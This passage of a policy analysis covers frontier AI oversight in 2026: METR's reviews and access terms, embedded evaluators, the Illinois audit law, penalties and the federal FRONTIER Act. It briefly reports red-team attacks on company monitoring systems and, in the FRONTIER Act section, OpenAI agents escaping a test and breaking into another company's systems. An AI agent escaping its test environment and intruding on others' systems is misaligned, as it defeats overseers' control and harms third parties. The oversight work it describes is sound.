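McCandlish's concern is reasonable, but it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors. A government office with suitable security could read the full version without publishing it, then tell the public whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion.

### Access and control over publication

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could examine | Company's control over publication | What the company removed |
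|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research in Anthropic's February report | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| May: Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Approval of non-public evidence | Nothing important, except where noted |
| October: misalignment in Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
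| November: automated research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR learned more from the November assessment than from the others, but could share less of its evidence. It did secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on that material. In May, METR had said it wanted companies to be able to redact sensitive details but not to have a general veto. The terms it described in November mention only redaction.

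In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not alter their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find a bad inference, but they will rarely discover that the company left out an inconvenient test result.

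METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR considered whether agents had the means to cause harm deliberately, a motive to try, and the opportunity to succeed. It gave each company a private report, and the companies then decided which of their non-public evidence METR could publish. Working with four companies made it easier to see which problems they shared. But the assessment covered only one month, from 16 February to 16 March, and only companies that had agreed to take part.

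METR has also tested safeguards directly, which can reveal undocumented weaknesses. METR's *Updates* report that one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR and a Redwood Research employee also found new flaws during a similar three-week test at OpenAI, and METR published the results in October.

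Giving outsiders this much access creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a reviewer that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

METR's review of the August report appeared 16 weeks after the end of the period the report covered. By then, Anthropic had finished training newer internal models. An evaluator working inside the company could raise a concern while staff were still deciding how to use a model.

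Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. METR's autumn reviews do not show how well embedded evaluation works. Jurkovic and his colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced its new access terms and did not have that access. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from the commitment.

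A company could still limit what embedded evaluators see or end the arrangement, and it would be most tempted to do so when they were about to report something embarrassing. A large developer could make its promise of access more credible by writing it into its safety framework, which California can enforce.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for an outside auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it on 29 September. The Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that broke its commitment by ignoring its auditor would not necessarily break the law.

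### How the Illinois audit will work

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. A company that first qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days before the requirement applies.

According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier-model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. It may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which may want to be hired again.

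The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit. It can restrict copying, impose confidentiality agreements and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. An auditor could see test logs and internal decisions that never appear in a public model report, but might have trouble showing them to an outside specialist for a second opinion.

The audit report must cover:

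- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements
- any material departures from them, the reasons, and how to correct them
- the quality of the developer's internal controls
- who carried out the audit, how they did it and how they handled conflicts of interest

The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Both offices can ask to see more. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators could return to it after an accident.

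### Why a compliant model may still be dangerous

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Illinois law's section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, but the law does not require the auditor to assess the model itself.

Suppose a company's framework calls for ten attempts at a biology test and treats the model as safe if all ten fail. If the model fails every time and the company publishes the result, the auditor can report full compliance. But ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so the model might still give dangerous help to a user who kept trying. An auditor competent in AI safety would probably notice this weakness, but the law does not make it a compliance failure.

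Checking whether developers follow their own procedures is still useful, because they sometimes fail to. An auditor could have found Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 before the company disclosed them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment. The auditor would also have had access to the evidence on the model's autonomy that outsiders lacked.

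The audit will also make vague promises more appealing, because a promise to test "for an appropriate period" is much harder to break than one to test for at least 20 days. Illinois would get more from its audits if it also set minimum standards for frameworks.

### Penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Similar to California's, according to METR | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
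| Available from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; 2028 for framework and audit duties | 2 August 2026 |

The EU's maximum fine rises with a developer's annual turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Several violations could add up to more, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine.

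The EU can also fine a company under Article 101 of the AI Act for obstructing an investigation, for example by refusing the Commission access to a model. By contrast, Anthropic could have turned METR away without any legal penalty.

Illinois comes closest among the states to requiring a licence. To operate a frontier model there, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it every year. The penalty for operating without a current statement, or for giving false information, is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 over a full year, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The state can use the filings to identify whom to supervise, but the penalty alone would hardly deter a company that wanted to avoid supervision.

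### Enforcement by December 2026

Of these jurisdictions, only California and the EU can already impose penalties under their frontier-model rules, and enforcement in both is at an early stage. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state's emergency office decided that OpenAI had not been required to report the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission gained its power to fine three weeks after that attack.

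New York is still preparing its oversight. The Paypers reports that the state may take action against large developers that miss the January deadline to register through its portal, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. DIGIT, the office that will supervise them, will get technical help from a Binghamton University research centre backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. That could give New York an outside opinion on the quality of a framework, which the Illinois audit does not provide.

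Smaller offices could also benefit from other states' work. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because DIGIT belongs to a financial regulator and the RAISE Act lets it share reports with other public bodies.

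The inquiries in Washington are partly political. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack on 30 September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have promised to investigate AI companies. A congressional committee can demand documents and make executives testify in public, but it cannot fine a developer for breaking California's law.

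### California's next steps

People who helped design California's approach want the state to strengthen it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. But it also concludes that California needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development.

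METR's reviewers needed internal data to challenge Anthropic's conclusion about its research. The state does not require outside checks, and SB 53 requires the company to send it only a summary of its own assessment. METR's experience suggests that such a summary would not give the state enough information to challenge the company's conclusions.

The Carnegie report's list of contributors also shows how small this field is. One of the report's writers now works at California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before moving, and a state office needs people who understand the technology. But California will need reviewers with no prospect of a job at the companies they assess, or at least clear rules about when they can take one.

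On 18 November, California published recommendations for a new law. Varona (2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to an emergency. The standards would address the main weakness of a procedural audit, which is that a company can comply merely by following an undemanding framework. These are only recommendations, though, and Congress could limit what California can adopt.

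### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Like the state laws, the bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of these developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess them continually. About five companies would fall into this second group.

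The bill would close two gaps in the state rules on incidents. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, without requiring that anyone was hurt. A developer would have to report stolen weights even if the thieves had not yet used them. It would arguably also have to report agents that escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July.

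The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order could last 45 days and a final one 90. But the bill as introduced had no whistleblower protections and did not let the new AI security office demand documents, so the office would depend heavily on what developers chose to report.

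### State or federal rules

The main dispute is over preemption, or federal law overriding state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

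Supporters of overriding state AI laws want companies to follow one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state requirements confuse companies and are especially hard on small businesses. His association estimates that overriding the state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster.

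That estimate is weak evidence for overriding the frontier laws. It relies on the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025 alone. The frontier laws place most of their duties on a few companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the three states copied much of one another's text. A company can meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. National security is a better argument for federal rules, because federal agencies have classified information and testing experience that a state emergency office lacks.

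Opponents of federal preemption fear losing existing protections. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah state representative Doug Fiefia argues that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to learn from. The Illinois audit is one such example, since it went further than the laws in California and New York. Fiefia also objected to a three-year ban on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." According to Saxena, that three-year term was in the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act came.

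Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so much state law. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption partly addresses his objection. But the July text does not make preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force, so if a court struck down the transparency rules, states might still be unable to replace them.

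Trahan proposed a different arrangement on 19 November, in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or adopt stronger protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that her revisions would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Such an order would go beyond a procedural audit, because a company that had followed its framework perfectly could still have to improve it.

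A federal minimum would protect the Illinois audit if the audit counted as stronger than the federal rules, but that may be hard to decide. Illinois requires a public summary of every audit, while a federal verifier might examine the models more closely and publish less. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is "more protective". Without a clear answer in the bill, developers and states could spend years in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center would have Congress match the strongest state protections, which would reduce the problem by giving states less reason to add their own.

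The bill is unlikely to settle any of this soon. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. By 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revisions. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

Democrats will then control both houses and could insist on stronger safeguards, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the number usually needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto a bill. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the states may have to defend their rules even if Congress does nothing.
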